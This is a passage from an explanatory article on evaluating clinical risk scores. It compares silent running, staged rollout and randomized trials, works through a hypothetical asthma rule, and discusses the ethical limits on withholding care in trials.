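| Silent running | The hospital calculates scores but hides them from staff | Groups with low scores that doctors nevertheless treat intensively | Any harm from following the score |
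| Staged introduction | Units start using the score at different times | Changes in a group's care and deaths when a unit starts | Harm or benefit that other changes over time conceal |
| Randomized trial of model use | Chance decides which doctors see the score | The effect of seeing the score on a group's care and deaths | Harm in small groups, or harm that doctors prevent by overruling the score |

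**Silent running** is the safest way to start because it leaves care unchanged. But the outcomes still reflect current care, so the model with the asthma rule would look accurate. Instead of relying on accuracy, the auditor should list the patients whom the model scores as low risk but doctors send to intensive care. In the invented cohort, the list would contain 900 asthmatic patients, and the auditor could ask the doctors why they had disagreed with the model. The auditor can also use the hidden scores later to check a threshold analysis, as was done at Stanford.

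**Staged introduction** allows comparisons between units that use the model and units that do not yet use it. Stanford introduced its alert in one unit in January 2021, a second in May and two more in October. Many hospitals instead compare one period before deployment with one period after it. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes such a study of 6,217 adults with sepsis in two emergency departments in San Diego. Studies limited to patients with sepsis need particular care because alerts could lead doctors to diagnose more mild cases, which would lower the death rate among diagnosed patients even if nobody benefited.

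Comparing doctors who respond quickly to alerts with those who respond slowly is even riskier. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, discusses a study in which hospital deaths were 18.7% lower, in relative terms, when staff confirmed a sepsis alert within three hours. The reviewers rated it at serious risk of bias, because doctors may respond faster when patients are more obviously ill or more staff are on duty. They also describe a before-and-after study that found a similar 17% reduction after adjusting for the mix of patients, the season and longer trends. This is better evidence, but the study did not assign alerts at random.

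**A randomized trial of model use** avoids these problems. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomizing which caregivers see the score, then comparing average outcomes between the two groups' patients. Randomizing individual patients would work less well if doctors applied what they had learned from the scores to patients whose scores they couldn't see. Such trials are rare. Gallo and colleagues cite a systematic review that found only one trial of an early warning score that randomized individual patients. That trial found no significant difference in transfers to intensive care.

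Even a good trial can miss a treatment-driven rule. Suppose each arm of a trial has 10,000 patients, including 1,000 with asthma. Doctors who see the score mostly overrule it, so the share of asthmatic patients in intensive care falls only from 90% to 81%. Their death rate rises from 7.4% to 8.7%, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The overall death rate rises from 9.1% to 9.2%. If the model also helped other patients, the overall death rate could fall instead.

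The change in treatment would be much easier to see. A fall from 900 to 810 asthmatic patients in intensive care is far too large to be due to chance. The auditor should therefore choose the suspect groups before the trial and track both how often doctors treat them and how many die. A fall in treatment is an early warning that doctors are following the rule, and it lets the hospital stop the trial before deaths accumulate.

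A trial also tests the score together with the instructions for using it. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) shows in simulations that the same model can produce very different outcomes under different decision rules. The asthma rule would do little harm in an alert that can only add care, so a trial of that alert could not show that the score is safe for deciding which patients to send home.

### Care that a test may not withhold

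The most direct test of the asthma rule would randomly assign half of the asthmatic patients to intensive care and keep the other half out. If the usual explanation of the rule is right, patients in the second half would die because of the test. Doctors may randomize a treatment when they are uncertain whether it helps, but they may not withhold care they know to be effective to test a model. The Pittsburgh investigators rejected a trial comparing home and hospital care for this reason.

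Doctors can more easily justify a trial that adds care, because no patient loses treatment they would otherwise have received. If doctors are unsure whether patients on the ordinary ward would benefit from intensive care, a hospital with spare intensive care beds could offer it to a random half of them. The auditor could combine the trial's risk ratio with the deaths among treated asthmatic patients to estimate those patients' risk of death without intensive care. This assumes that intensive care helps them as much as it helps the trial patients, so the auditor should repeat the calculation with smaller benefits.

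The same limit applies to trials of the model itself. If earlier tests have confirmed a treatment-driven rule, the hospital has to repair the model before the trial. Otherwise it would randomly assign some asthmatic patients to doctors whose software recommends too little care.
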